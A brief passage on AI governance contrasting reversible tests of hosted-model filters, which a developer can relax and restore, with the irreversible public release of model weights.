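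A government or developer that suspects a limit is useless can sometimes test this by lifting it temporarily. The developer of a hosted model can relax a filter, watch what users do and restore the filter if misuse rises. Developers can't test the release of a model's weights this way, because they can't recall the weights once they are published.
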